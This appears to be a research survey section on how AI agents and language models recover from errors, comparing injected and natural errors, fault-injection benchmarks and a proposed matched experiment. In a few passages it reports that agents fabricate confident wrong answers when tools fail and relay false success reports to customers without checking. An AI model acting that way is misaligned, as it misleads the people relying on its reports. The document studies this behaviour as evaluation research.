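In *ReflectPO*, Qwen3-8B recovered from 19 percent of its erroneous steps and corrected every error in 14 percent of the runs that contained errors. If recoveries were independent, it would correct both errors in a two-error run less than 4 percent of the time. So either most of these runs contained only one error, or recoveries were concentrated in certain runs.

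A stronger test would restart an agent many times from the same point just before a mistake. The agent would make the mistake on some attempts and choose correctly on others. Comparing later error rates between the two groups would show the effect of the agent's own mistake, because the task and the earlier history would be identical. This only works if the agent sometimes chooses correctly, and for most of the pivotal mistakes in He and colleagues' household game, an experimenter would need hundreds of restarts to see one correct choice.

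## Training on artificial errors and testing on real ones

One way to teach recovery is to put artificial errors into the training data and show the learner how to correct them. If artificial errors were a good substitute for the learner's own, researchers could avoid the much harder work of collecting real mistakes. The method often works for robots, but results with language models are mixed. In the most direct test, much of the skill did not carry over to natural errors.

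### Adding noise to the expert's actions

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's commands during a demonstration, so that the training data include the expert's corrections. The expert stays in control throughout, whereas DAgger may let a poor early learner do something dangerous.

1. Collect demonstrations with some initial level of noise.
2. Train a learner to predict the action that the expert intended in each state, without the noise.
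3. Measure how the learner's actions differ from the expert's, and fit the noise to these differences.
4. Scale the noise to the error expected of the final learner.
5. Collect more demonstrations with the new noise, add them to the data and repeat.

For continuous actions, the fitted noise has the covariance

Σ = average of (a_learner − a_expert)(a_learner − a_expert)ᵀ

If the learner's errors are mostly sideways, most of the noise will be sideways too.

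Let D be the KL divergence between the learner's runs and the noisy demonstrations, each T steps long. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss on its own runs differs from its total loss on the demonstrations by at most T√(D/2). With T = 100 and D = 0.02, the difference is at most 10, which equals the maximum loss over 10 steps. Laskey and colleagues prove that Gaussian noise always reduces D if the learner makes errors. This guarantee is weak because, without noise, D is infinite when the expert would never take the learner's wrong actions, so any finite D is a reduction.

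The experiments are better evidence. On four simulated walking tasks, DART performed as well as DAgger, and on the hardest, a humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. During data collection, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 percent, whereas DAgger's learners received over 80 percent less reward than the expert. Four people also taught a real robot to push objects aside and reach a bottle of mustard. After 40 demonstrations, it succeeded 49 percent of the time with behaviour cloning and 79 percent with DART. Doubling DART's target noise level lowered its success rate to 72 percent, perhaps because people found it harder to demonstrate the task.

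Laskey and colleagues also derive a version for discrete actions, in which the expert takes a random wrong action as often as the learner disagrees with it. This matches the learner's error rate but not its choice of errors. For the coding agent, this method would insert an edit to `invoice.py` no more often than an edit to any other wrong file.

### When plain noise is enough

Noise that was the same in every direction did badly in Laskey and colleagues' tests, but in Zhang and colleagues' simulations it matched DAgger and DART on one running task and was more reliable on a humanoid. The size of the noise may explain the disagreement. Laskey and colleagues left the noise at a standard deviation of 1 for every component of the action. A setting that Zhang and colleagues call sizable changes each component by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

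Their theorem covers a mixture of half clean and half noisy demonstrations. It bounds the learner's error over a whole run by a constant times

T · (error on the demonstrations) / σ²

where σ is the size of the noise. More noise improves the bound up to a limit, which depends on how smoothly the expert's actions and the system vary. Nobody has to fit the noise to the learner, because the learner's errors and the noise both enter through the actions. The deviations that grow fastest are also the ones that noise makes largest, so they get the most corrective examples.

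The training data must record the actions the expert chose, before noise was added. When Zhang and colleagues trained a learner on the noisy actions instead, it performed catastrophically. The data also needs demonstrations without noise, because noise can shift the expert's average path, and a learner that saw only noisy runs might never match the expert's normal path.

### Artificial views of the road

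In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a steering policy in two simulators built from recordings of human driving. One simulator redraws each camera image as it would look from a slightly different position, usually within 4 metres of the original. The other uses a learned model to generate new video. A separate model, which is also given the human driver's position a few seconds later, supplies a path back to normal driving.

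In this work, the policy's actions move the simulated car, so the deviations are the policy's own even though the images are artificial. The method is therefore closer to DAgger than to DART, although Wu and colleagues cite it as an example of random camera perturbation.

| Training | Settled in the lane | Completed a lane change | Error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
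| Redrawn images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Generated video | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy with the lowest error on recorded drives was by far the worst at driving. The lane tests start the car with small offsets, so they measure recovery from deviations the experimenters chose. Goff and colleagues also deployed both simulator-trained policies in real cars as part of a driver-assistance system.

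The redrawn images contain distortions that grow as the camera moves further from its original position. A policy can learn to steer by these distortions, which works in the simulator but not on a road. Goff and colleagues reduced this reliance by limiting how much information the policy's image-processing network could pass on. A language model could similarly learn to react to whatever makes an inserted error look artificial.

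### Why nearby examples are useful to a robot

Suppose an expert driver corrects half of any sideways offset at each step. If the car stays in the centre of the lane, the demonstrations contain only zero offsets and zero corrections. If noise pushes the car 30 centimetres to the left, the expert moves it 15 centimetres to the right. From a few such examples, a learner can infer that an offset of 10 centimetres needs a correction of 5, even if it never saw that offset. The noise therefore only has to surround the states that the learner's errors lead to, and doesn't have to reproduce the errors themselves.

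A car 10 centimetres off centre needs much the same steering whether noise or a bad decision put it there. The cause of an error can matter more for a coding agent, because its history includes its reasons for each edit. The right repair after a mistaken edit to `invoice.py` also can't be interpolated from the repairs for two other files.

### The test on language models

Inspired by robotics, Wu and colleagues tried error injection on three small language models: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers step by step. The other was a 4-by-4 Sudoku in which every move fills a cell that has only one possible number left.

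They fine-tuned two versions of each model. One trained only on correct solutions. For the other, a fifth of the solutions contained one to four errors at random steps. Each error replaced a correct step with three parts:

1. A wrong step, such as 9872 + 86380 = 106252.
2. The sentence "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. The correct step, 9872 + 86380 = 96252.

The loss excluded the first part, which contained the wrong step, so it trained the model to announce and correct the error but not to make it. The wrong step was still in the model's context.

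The multiplication errors imitated those that fine-tuned models made. Half of the errors in additions were wrong carries, and most of the rest changed one or two digits. To check the match, Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions in which a model trained on correct solutions had made an error, and generated 10,000 artificial errors at each step where the model had gone wrong. The model's exact error appeared among them in 95.3 percent of cases for Qwen, 99.0 percent for Gemma and 96.0 percent for Llama.

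In the main test, the error-trained model continued solutions that had been cut off just after the first error. It was counted as recognizing the error if it announced the mistake immediately, and as correcting it if it then gave a correct step. The natural errors came from the sibling model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
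| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognition | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognition | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognition | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Correction | 99% | 40% |

Training on errors raised final accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama but did not improve it for Gemma.

Models often recognised an error and then repeated it. Wu and colleagues write that this almost always happened when a model recognised an error but didn't correct it. They also report that Qwen repeated the original error in 25 percent of its failed corrections on multiplication. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the rates in the table imply that nearly two thirds of those failures followed a recognised error. Sampling with more randomness did not, in general, significantly raise correction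 rates, which suggests that the models still gave the wrong answer the highest probability.

### A rule that corrects only inserted errors

A simple rule would produce much of this pattern. After each step, the model compares the step with what it would have written, and if the two differ, it marks the step as a mistake and writes its own version. Suppose a model always writes its most likely step and gets 95 percent of steps right. When someone inserts errors at random steps, the rule corrects about 95 percent of them. It corrects none of the model's own errors, because those are what the model would have written, so the model's final accuracy stays the same.

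Training on inserted errors may do little to teach a model to handle its own. After training on correct solutions, Qwen solved 92 percent of the multiplication problems, which take seven steps each. If errors are independent, it got about 1.2 percent of steps wrong. Wu and colleagues inserted errors at random steps, so only about 1.2 percent of the insertions would land where Qwen was likely to err. The injector can therefore cover nearly all of Qwen's errors even though they make up hardly any of the training data.

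The rule would also explain why Qwen still corrected 40 percent of the natural errors. Another model from the same family made those errors, and the tested model may have been able to do some of those sums correctly.

This explanation is incomplete. Llama solved only 2 percent of the multiplication problems, which implies that it got over 40 percent of steps wrong. Many inserted errors must therefore have fallen on steps it could not do, yet it remained unable to correct natural errors, probably because it could not do the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may instead learn separate mechanisms for computing a step and checking it, but not learn to use the check to change the computation.

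They chose Sudoku partly because checking a move is easier than finding one, yet error recognition still collapsed. Checking is not always trivial, though, since a move can follow the rules and still count as an error because another number was possible in that cell.

The comparison has other limits besides the small models, toy tasks and borrowed errors. Wu and colleagues measured coverage only for multiplication, so the largest drop, in Sudoku, may partly be because the artificial errors imitated natural ones poorly. The natural errors also came from problems that the sibling got wrong, while the artificial ones could be in any problem. A fairer test would insert an artificial error at each step where the model made a natural one. If the model corrected the artificial errors much more often than the natural ones, the problem's difficulty could not be the reason.

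### Corrections collected in advance

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a related problem in larger models. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now several generations old, to answer a question and then revise the answer. During supervised fine-tuning on corrections collected in advance, the model came to correct more of the base model's answers but fewer of its own.

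Kumar and colleagues' alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. When the model had to repair faulty programs supplied by the experimenters, SCoRe raised its score from 47.3 to 60.6 percent. Kumar and colleagues report that fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers worked nearly as well on this test. But when the model had to revise its own programs, the same fine-tuning made it worse at self-correction than it had been before. The repair test alone would have made the two methods look about equally good.

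These errors were real mistakes by a language model, so artificial wording cannot explain the failure. As training changes the mistakes a model makes, corrections collected beforehand gradually stop matching them.

SCoRe's gains were modest. After training, the model's second answers to a set of mathematics problems were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. It fixed 14.5 percent of its wrong answers, up from 9.5 percent before training. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The rate of such changes fell from 15.8 to 1.4 percent.

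### Errors in pretraining

Inserted errors were much more useful in an experiment in *Physics of Language Models* by Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024). They pretrained small models on school mathematics problems written by a program. Each step of a solution names a quantity and then calculates it. The models' most common mistake is to name a quantity they cannot calculate yet, because it depends on others they have not calculated. Ye and colleagues inserted such mistakes at random and followed each with a marker that cancelled it and then the correct step.

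Inserting a mistake before about half of the steps in the training data raised accuracy on the hardest problems in one test set from 78 to 94 percent. The amount of training text was the same with and without mistakes, so the models given mistakes trained on fewer problems. Models trained at an insertion rate of 20 percent made few errors, cancelling fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, because the correct step was still the most likely continuation. The wrong steps did not need to be left out of the loss.

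Ye and colleagues also tried cheaper mistakes. They took a quantity from later in the solution and inserted it too early, without checking whether the model could already calculate it. The average accuracies over all their test sets were:

| Insertion rate | Genuine mistakes | Cheap mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 74.6% |

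The easy-to-generate mistakes worked about as well at moderate rates, but did serious harm at 50 percent, probably because many of the cancelled steps were correct.

The stage of training also mattered. When Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on correct solutions and adjusted a small set of its weights using the same error data, accuracy hardly improved and sometimes fell. Accuracy did improve when they trained all the weights on as much text as the model had seen in pretraining.

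One of their side results shows that arbitrary errors can be misleading. They trained a small detector on a model's internal activations to predict whether the model could calculate a given quantity next. The detector was 99 percent accurate over all quantities, but it caught only about 60 percent of the model's own mistakes. Having the model try again when such a detector flagged a mistake raised accuracy on one set of hard problems only from 78 to 80 percent.

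The final accuracies come from models working alone, so any errors they recovered from were their own. In that respect, this is a better test than having a model continue a sibling's solution. But accuracy does not measure how often a model recovered. Practice with cancelled steps may also have taught the models which quantities to avoid, so that they made fewer mistakes.

### Wrong calls in an agent's history

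The recovery variant in *Agentic-DPO* inserts a faulty tool call, and the tool returns an error message. The expert's next action then begins with a sentence acknowledging the failure. The model is trained to prefer this action over a wrong one that it would probably have chosen itself.

Removing the recovery variant from training lowered accuracy on a modified tool-use benchmark from 85.5 to 78.5 percent for Qwen3.5-2B, and from 72.8 to 65.3 percent for Gemma3-4B. On the original benchmark, the losses were only 1.7 and 0.4 points. The modified benchmark renames tools, rewords instructions and adds irrelevant text, but it does not require the agent to recover from a mistake. The result is therefore evidence that training on varied histories makes a model more robust, not that it recovers better. Even that is uncertain, because the appendix's list of variants used for this benchmark omits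 the recovery variant.

A test on complete customer-service tasks is more relevant to an agent's own errors. Qwen3.5-9B completed 21.7 percent of tasks after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.8 percent after fine-tuning with varied histories and tool formats. Adding the comparison with the model's own likely wrong actions raised the completion rate to 41.4 percent. Using the model's own errors may explain the gain, but this step also introduced a different training objective.

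*Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), which trains a model to reason about audio, reports a case where artificial errors were the better training material. From 50,000 questions, another model's artificial errors produced 31,400 usable examples of wrong reasoning followed by a correction, while one round of sampling the audio model's own errors produced 4,100. A second round added 4,300, but 1,800 of those were for questions already covered. The paper also argues that a model's own errors give it little new information. However, there were over seven times as many artificial examples as first-round examples, so quantity could account for much of the advantage.

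### What could explain the split

Only Wu and colleagues compared recovery from inserted errors with recovery from natural ones. The studies with positive results on language models measured final accuracy or robustness to changed prompts, which can improve even if recovery doesn't change. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in what the studies measured.

The kind of correction probably matters too. In Ye and colleagues' problems, a model that retracts a step can often choose among several other quantities, and there are few enough possible mistakes that randomly inserted errors cover them well. A multiplication step has only one right answer, and a model that gets the step wrong has just failed to find it. Training the model to correct errors in calculations it can already do will not help much with the ones it can't.

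The amount of training may also explain why the results differ. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on about 40,000 solutions, while Ye and colleagues needed pretraining or something close to it. Nobody has combined the two experiments by pretraining a model on inserted errors and then counting how many of its own errors it corrects.

For a coding agent, these differences suggest that training on artificial errors should work best for mistakes that cause a visible failure, such as a misspelt function name that makes the next test crash. The error message is the same whoever misspelt the name, and the agent knows the right spelling. An edit to `invoice.py` that the agent made because it misunderstood the time-zone code is more like Qwen's wrong sums. Training on inserted edits might teach the agent to say that it had made a mistake and then edit `invoice.py` again with the same misunderstanding.

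## What injected-error tests measure and how to relate them to natural recovery

Let V(s) be the chance, earlier written r(s), that an agent recovers from error state s within the step limit. The new letter avoids confusion with the per-step chance r in the two-state model. Here s includes the environment as well as the history. If P is the distribution of the states in a test, then

measured recovery = Σ P(s) · V(s)

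V depends on the agent, the environment and the criterion. P depends on the test's design and can change the result a great deal. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected failed runs from six agents that operate desktop applications. They found the step where each run went wrong and had agents take over at that point or up to 25 steps later. When one agent they trained, ReRail-35B-A3B, took over immediately after the wrong step, it completed the task in at least one of three attempts for 16.6 percent of Kimi-K3's errors, 12.7 percent of EvoCUA-32B's and 4.7 percent of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's. The recovering agent and the criterion were the same each time, so most of this spread probably comes from the error states and the tasks they belong to.

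### A bound on the gap

Taking the injected rate first, the earlier formula for the difference between injected and natural recovery is

gap = Σ [P_injected(s) − P_own(s)] · V(s)

Some states are more common among the injected errors, and others are more common among the agent's own. Both distributions add up to 1, so the total excess on one side equals the total excess on the other. This amount is the total variation distance,

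D = ½ Σ |P_injected(s) − P_own(s)|

The gap is largest when the agent always recovers from the states that injection makes too common and never from those it makes too rare. It then equals D. In the opposite case it equals −D, so the two recovery rates can never differ by more than D. If V only varies between V_min and V_max, the bound is tighter:

|gap| ≤ (V_max − V_min) · D

In the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar steps, the injected-error test gave a recovery rate of 83 percent, but the true rate was 36 percent. D is 0.90 − 0.23 = 0.67 and V ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, so the bound is 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.47, which equals the gap between the two rates.

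The bound is almost uninformative when D is measured over complete histories, because long histories so rarely match that the estimate of D from any finite sample is close to 1. Grouping histories by a few features, such as the type of error and how familiar the step is, gives a smaller D, but the bound then holds only if V is about the same for every history in a group.

A classifier can give a lower bound on D. The best possible classifier labels (1 + D)/2 of the histories correctly when shown equal numbers of injected and natural ones, so an accuracy of 95 percent means that D is at least 0.9. A large D allows a large gap in recovery but doesn't prove that there is one, because the classifier might be using a hidden formatting tag that has no effect on recovery. Poor accuracy doesn't prove that D is small either, because a better classifier might exist.

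### Correcting the rate by reweighting

If we knew both distributions, we could correct an injection test by counting each tested state more or less heavily:

own recovery = Σ P_injected(s) · w(s) · V(s), where w(s) = P_own(s) / P_injected(s)

This requires the test to include every kind of state that the agent's own errors lead to, and to include enough of each.

Suppose an agent makes two kinds of error, slips and misunderstandings. It recovers from 90 percent of slips and 25 percent of misunderstandings, and 80 percent of its own errors are misunderstandings. It therefore recovers from 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 38 percent, of its own errors. An experimenter injects 98 slips and 2 misunderstandings. To match the agent's own mix of errors, each injected slip gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.98, or about 0.2, and each injected misunderstanding gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.02, or 40.

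If the agent recovers from 88 of the 98 slips, everything else depends on the two misunderstandings:

| Misunderstandings recovered | Probability | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 56% | 18% |
| 1 of 2 | 38% | 58% |
| 2 of 2 | 6% | 98% |

The estimate is right on average, but no single experiment can come within 19 points of the true value. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a standard measure of this problem. Here it is about 3, so the 100 tests give about as much information as three natural errors would.

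If the test contains no misunderstandings at all, reweighting its results can't correct for their absence. The slips contribute 18 points and the misunderstandings could contribute anything from 0 to 80, so the recovery rate could be anywhere from 18 to 98 percent. Even a wide range of errors isn't enough by itself. The injector that Wu and colleagues used could produce nearly all of their models' natural mistakes, yet training on its output did little to help models correct them.

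Weights for whole histories are much worse. If another model wrote the history, the weight is a product of one ratio per step, π(a | s) / q(a | s), where π is the tested agent and q is the other model, because the environment's probabilities cancel. Suppose the two models are so similar that each ratio is 1.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The average weight is exactly 1 for any length, but after 100 steps the typical weight is about 0.009 and a few histories have enormous weights. The effective sample size falls by a factor of 1.09 per step, or about 5,500 over 100 steps. The ratios for real steps vary far more than this because each step contains many tokens.

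An experimenter can avoid most of the problem by injecting errors into the agent's own runs. If the injection point is a random step of such a run and the agent takes over right after it, the earlier ratios are all 1, and

w ∝ π(wrong step | s) / g(wrong step | s)

where g is the rule for choosing the mistake. This is one ratio instead of a hundred. It can still be extreme: an error the agent would make once in a million attempts gets almost no weight, however many times the experimenter injects it. Each further step that the experimenter writes before handing over adds another ratio.

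### Which way injection errs

The formula implies that injected-error tests overstate recovery when they put obvious errors where the agent is competent. Tests of desktop agents may well do this. Among the failures Hu and colleagues collected, 57 percent of root causes were planning or perception mistakes, such as choosing records from the wrong year, and 19 percent were execution mistakes, such as a misplaced click. They estimate that 71 percent of the errors in GUI-Reflection, a data set of injected errors, are execution mistakes. Bu and colleagues found that agents recover from execution mistakes much more often than from planning errors or misjudged progress.

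The difference in error types is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Hu and colleagues count a step as a root cause only if the agent never undid it and the run failed, so their data leave out natural errors that the agent corrected, such as a misplaced click.

To test the prediction, an experimenter could restart the agent many times just before each injected error and count how often it errs there on its own. If the prediction is right, it should recover less often from the injected errors at steps where it often errs on its own.

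Injection should understate recovery when the inserted text is incoherent or unlike anything the agent writes, because the agent has to continue from that text. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which hardware faults made Qwen3.6-27B produce malformed tool calls and "token storms", where the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. The agent still completed the task 24.4 percent of the time after a malformed tool call, but never after a token storm. An injected paragraph of nonsense might have a similar effect to a token storm. However, the fault that caused the storm may also have affected later steps, so the strange text might not be what prevented recovery.

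A cleaner test would insert the same wrong action at the same step in several wordings, ranging from typical of the agent to bizarre. If recovery doesn't fall as the wording becomes less likely, the prediction is wrong. Recovery could rise at first, since models sometimes detect a prefill and might check it more carefully.

The ranking of two agents can also change, as in this example:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
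|---|---|---|
| Recovery from slips | 95% | 80% |
| Recovery from misunderstandings | 20% | 40% |
| Injection test, 90% slips | 88% | 76% |
| Own errors, 25% slips | 39% | 50% |

Here both agents make the same mix of errors. In practice the mixes differ, so an agent that is better at repairing every kind of error can still have the lower recovery rate if most of its errors are hard to repair.

*CUA-Recovery* reports results in which two agents rank differently on completing tasks and on recovering from errors. Kimi-K3 completes 67 percent of a set of desktop tasks from a clean start, and ReRail completes 24.5 percent. But when both start immediately after Kimi-K3's errors, ReRail recovers 16.6 percent of the time and Kimi-K3 11.6 percent. The comparison is unfair to Kimi-K3 because it had already failed once from every one of those states. Testing a dozen agents on both injected errors and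 their own, with the same criterion, would provide stronger evidence. If the two rankings differed only by chance, there would be little reason to worry in practice that tests with injected errors rank agents wrongly.

### When the fault is in the environment

When a test injects faults into the environment rather than into the agent's actions, the agent still chooses every action in its history. If the test environment fails in the same ways as the real one, at the same points and for as long, the agent meets the same distribution of states in the test as it would in use. This kind of injection can therefore be faithful if the experimenters know how real tools fail.

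In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public code repositories for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. They used the reported failures to set how often each type of injected fault occurs and how long it lasts. Their software sits between the agent and its tools and can return an error, alter a result, delay it or never reply.

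The study covered two open-weight models in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. A language model scored each task, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when faults were injected. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter model, although the margin of error is wide.

The types of fault are better grounded here than in most tests, but how long they last is less well grounded. About 91 percent of the faults in the profile are permanent, meaning the tool keeps failing until someone fixes it. People are more likely to report a tool that is always broken than one that fails once and then works, which is why Iannillo and colleagues call their mix a stress profile. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent, so the fall to 3.23 is good evidence about agents whose tools stay broken but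 almost no evidence about brief outages.

The 60 percent drop in score is not a recovery rate. No fault occurred in 12 percent of the runs with faults switched on, and excluding those runs makes the drop 67 percent. Some of the remaining tasks may have been impossible once a tool had failed permanently. Agents could also score well without recovering. One got no results from the tool, converted every unit from memory, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

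In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made sure every task had another way to reach the answer. Their agents work with real files, databases and a local web server, and the experimenters know the correct result. Across 2,100 runs with faults, four agents gave the right answer in 19 to 68 percent of cases and confidently stated a wrong one in 6 to 26 percent.

In one experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task, the tool and the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 16.0 percent of runs when the tool refused the request, 19.8 percent when it returned an empty result and 35.2 percent when it returned part of the data as if it were complete. A test that used only refusals would underestimate how often agents fabricate answers when data is truncated.

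The experimenters set timeouts, network errors and locked databases to clear on each retry with probability one half, so an agent that retried three times would succeed 87.5 percent of the time. If real outages cleared on only a tenth of retries, the same agent would succeed 27 percent of the time. The measured recovery rate therefore depends partly on that probability.

The measured recovery rate also depends on which repairs the test allows. When a file was unreadable, DeepSeek-V4 recovered in 81.9 percent of runs if it could change the file's permissions and in 9.7 percent if the sandbox prevented this.

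The timing of injected faults is often the least realistic part of these tests. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the median fault occurred at step 3, and 42 percent occurred at step 1 or 2, while the reference solutions had a median of 7 calls. An agent whose tool fails at step 2 has little work to lose. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injects faults into a real installation of the code-hosting software GitLab, but Gupta acknowledges that their timing and frequency do not come from records of actual outages. Using such records would make these tests more realistic than building a more elaborate sandbox would.

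### Whether the agent had seen the contrary evidence

Even when a fault is realistic, the agent's choices after the fault determine what it knows when it acts. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined this in *SSCBench*, using 1,191 runs with faults in which five agents handled simulated airline and retail customers. In one type of fault, the agent asks to change a reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays unchanged. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation again. It adopts the fault if it relies on the false report, for instance by telling the customer that the flight has changed.

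In the 141 runs used for the main analysis of this fault, agents adopted it 101 times. Adoption doesn't by itself show that an agent ignored the evidence against the report, because in 57 of those 101 runs the agent didn't look and the evidence never appeared. It appeared in the other 44, but only 17 agents saw it before they first used the false information, and 27 saw it afterwards.

The five agents looked up the reservation before using the information in 57 of the 141 runs, and adopted the fault in 17 of those (30 percent). They adopted it in all 84 runs where they hadn't checked first. So the overall adoption rate of 72 percent mostly reflects how often agents checked. GPT-5.6 Luna checked first in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never checked in any of its 30. Agents that didn't check are still responsible for the error, because they could always have checked, but they need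 a different remedy from agents that see the evidence and ignore it.

When He, Dong and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which the evidence arrived in time fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and adoption rose from 76 to 115. Two benchmarks that inject the same fault could therefore get very different results for the same agent if only one of them includes such a cue.

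The study also separates three outcomes that a single recovery score may combine: avoiding the false claim, withdrawing it later and repairing its effects. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late, 26 no longer stood by the false report at the end. That counts as recovery if the criterion is what the agent believes, but not if it is whether the customer has the right flight, because that requires someone to change the reservation.

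### Recovery rates from natural runs

Researchers can check an injection test by comparing its results with recovery in ordinary runs. Duan and colleagues' ReInBench data set contains 1,403 natural errors from 1,259 runs, and the agents recovered from 725 of these errors, or 52 percent. The rate was 55 percent on desktop tasks and 33 percent on web tasks. The web runs used a different model and agent framework and came without screenshots, so the type of task may not explain the difference.

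The difference between this 52 percent and a rate from an injection test can't be attributed to injection alone. Duan and colleagues measure local recovery, whereas many injection tests measure completion of the task. The agent also has only the steps remaining in the run in which to recover. Half of the recoveries on desktop tasks took no more than two steps, but the longest took 78, and an error near the end of a run doesn't leave enough steps for a recovery that long.

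They also count an error as new if the agent fixes it and then makes it again, but count five failed attempts to fix the same error as one error. An agent that clicks on the wrong field and corrects itself five times therefore adds five recoveries, while an agent that never gets out of a loop adds one failure. An injection test usually has one error per run and gives each error the same weight.

*CUA-Recovery* also uses natural errors from desktop tasks, and its agents did far worse. When six agents resumed their own failed runs, the best result at any point of takeover was 25.5 percent, even with three attempts at each state. The criterion was stricter, because the agent had to complete a long task. The choice of states also lowered the rate. If a run fails whenever the agent doesn't recover, then the errors in failed runs have the distribution

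P_failed(s) ∝ P_own(s) · [1 − V(s)]

Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of recovering from half of its errors and a 10 percent chance of recovering from the other half. Its overall recovery rate is 50 percent. Now suppose a test restarts the agent from the errors in its failed runs. Nine in ten of those errors are the harder kind, so the agent will recover from only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent, of them. The test underestimates the agent's recovery rate by 32 points, even though all the errors are the agent's own.

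Selecting successful runs creates the opposite problem. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that 71 percent of the successful runs of command-line coding agents included recovery from at least one error. Such recoveries are therefore common, but the 71 percent figure isn't a recovery rate because it leaves out errors in failed runs.

Mixing natural and injected errors in one score, as *ParaRecover* does, doesn't solve the problem either. If a quarter of the errors in such a benchmark are natural and the overall recovery rate is 70 percent, the rate for natural errors could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with a matching rate of 93 to 60 percent for injected ones. Reporting the two groups separately would take no extra work.

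### A matched experiment

To isolate the effect of injection, an experimenter needs different kinds of error at the same step of the same run. The procedure could be:

1. Run the agent many times on each task, saving its history and the environment at every step.
2. Mark the errors in all runs, including the successful ones, and draw a random sample of them.
3. Go back to the moment before each sampled error and create four versions of the next step, each containing a mistake from a different source.
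4. Carry out the wrong step in the restored environment, so that the record and the files agree.
5. Let the agent continue several times from each version, with the same step limit.

The four sources, with examples from the billing program, are:

| Source of the mistake | How to get it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Keep the agent's original wrong step | It edits `invoice.py`, where the date is printed |
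| Resampled | Let the agent act again until it makes a mistake | It edits `invoice.py` in another way, or edits the invoice template |
| Other model | Let a different model act until it makes a mistake | It changes the server's clock settings |
| Rule-made | Apply a fixed procedure to a correct step | It replaces `timezone.py` with a random file name |

The natural and resampled mistakes come from the same policy in the same situation, so their recovery rates should agree apart from chance. If they don't, something is wrong with the experiment, such as an improperly restored environment. This check is worth doing before interpreting the other two versions. A difference between rule-made and natural mistakes then shows the effect of choosing the wrong step by rule, because the task and everything before that step are identical.

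To measure how the placement of injected errors affects recovery, the experimenter can add rule-made mistakes at random steps of the agent's runs and compare them with rule-made mistakes at the steps where the agent really erred. Suppose the agent recovers from 83 percent of the mistakes at random steps, 50 percent of those at the steps where it really erred, and 36 percent of its natural errors. Placement then accounts for 33 points of the 47-point gap between injected errors at random steps and natural errors, and the choice of mistake accounts for the other 14.

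The people or programs that score the runs should not be told where each mistake came from. Before the agent continues, someone should write down what would count as recovery, such as the wrong edit no longer affecting the invoices. The scorers then need only that condition, the later steps and the final state of the files. All four versions should use the same formatting and treat private reasoning the same way. A person or a stronger agent should also try to recover from a sample of the states, to estimate how many of the errors can be repaired at all.

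For every inserted step, the experimenter should report how likely the tested agent was to produce it. The probability of the exact text helps detect odd wording, but it is tiny for any long step. The probability of the action is easier to interpret, and repeated sampling can estimate it even when a developer doesn't reveal token probabilities. If the agent edits `invoice.py` in 30 of 100 attempts, an injected edit to that file is a realistic error at that step, provided its wording and reasoning are also typical of the agent. If the agent never edits the file in 100 attempts, recovery from the injected edit is weak evidence of how it recovers from its own errors there.

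*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every tool response in a run, then replays the run with one response changed. Calls that match the original run get their recorded responses, and once the agent does something new, its calls go to the live tools. When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios with the same recorded responses, every pass or fail result stayed the same. *AgentCheck* changes what a tool returns, but the same approach could be used to change what the agent did.

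The experiment would need about 190 errors of each kind to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 36 and 50 percent, if each error gave one independent result. Comparing versions of the same step should reduce that number. Continuing several times from each state makes the estimate for that state more precise, but the experiment still needs a wide range of states. Some steps will also be hard to match. An agent that is almost certain to make one particular mistake will repeat it when resampled, and another model may never err at that step. The comparison with the other model is then limited to steps where both make mistakes, which may exclude the errors most specific to the agent.
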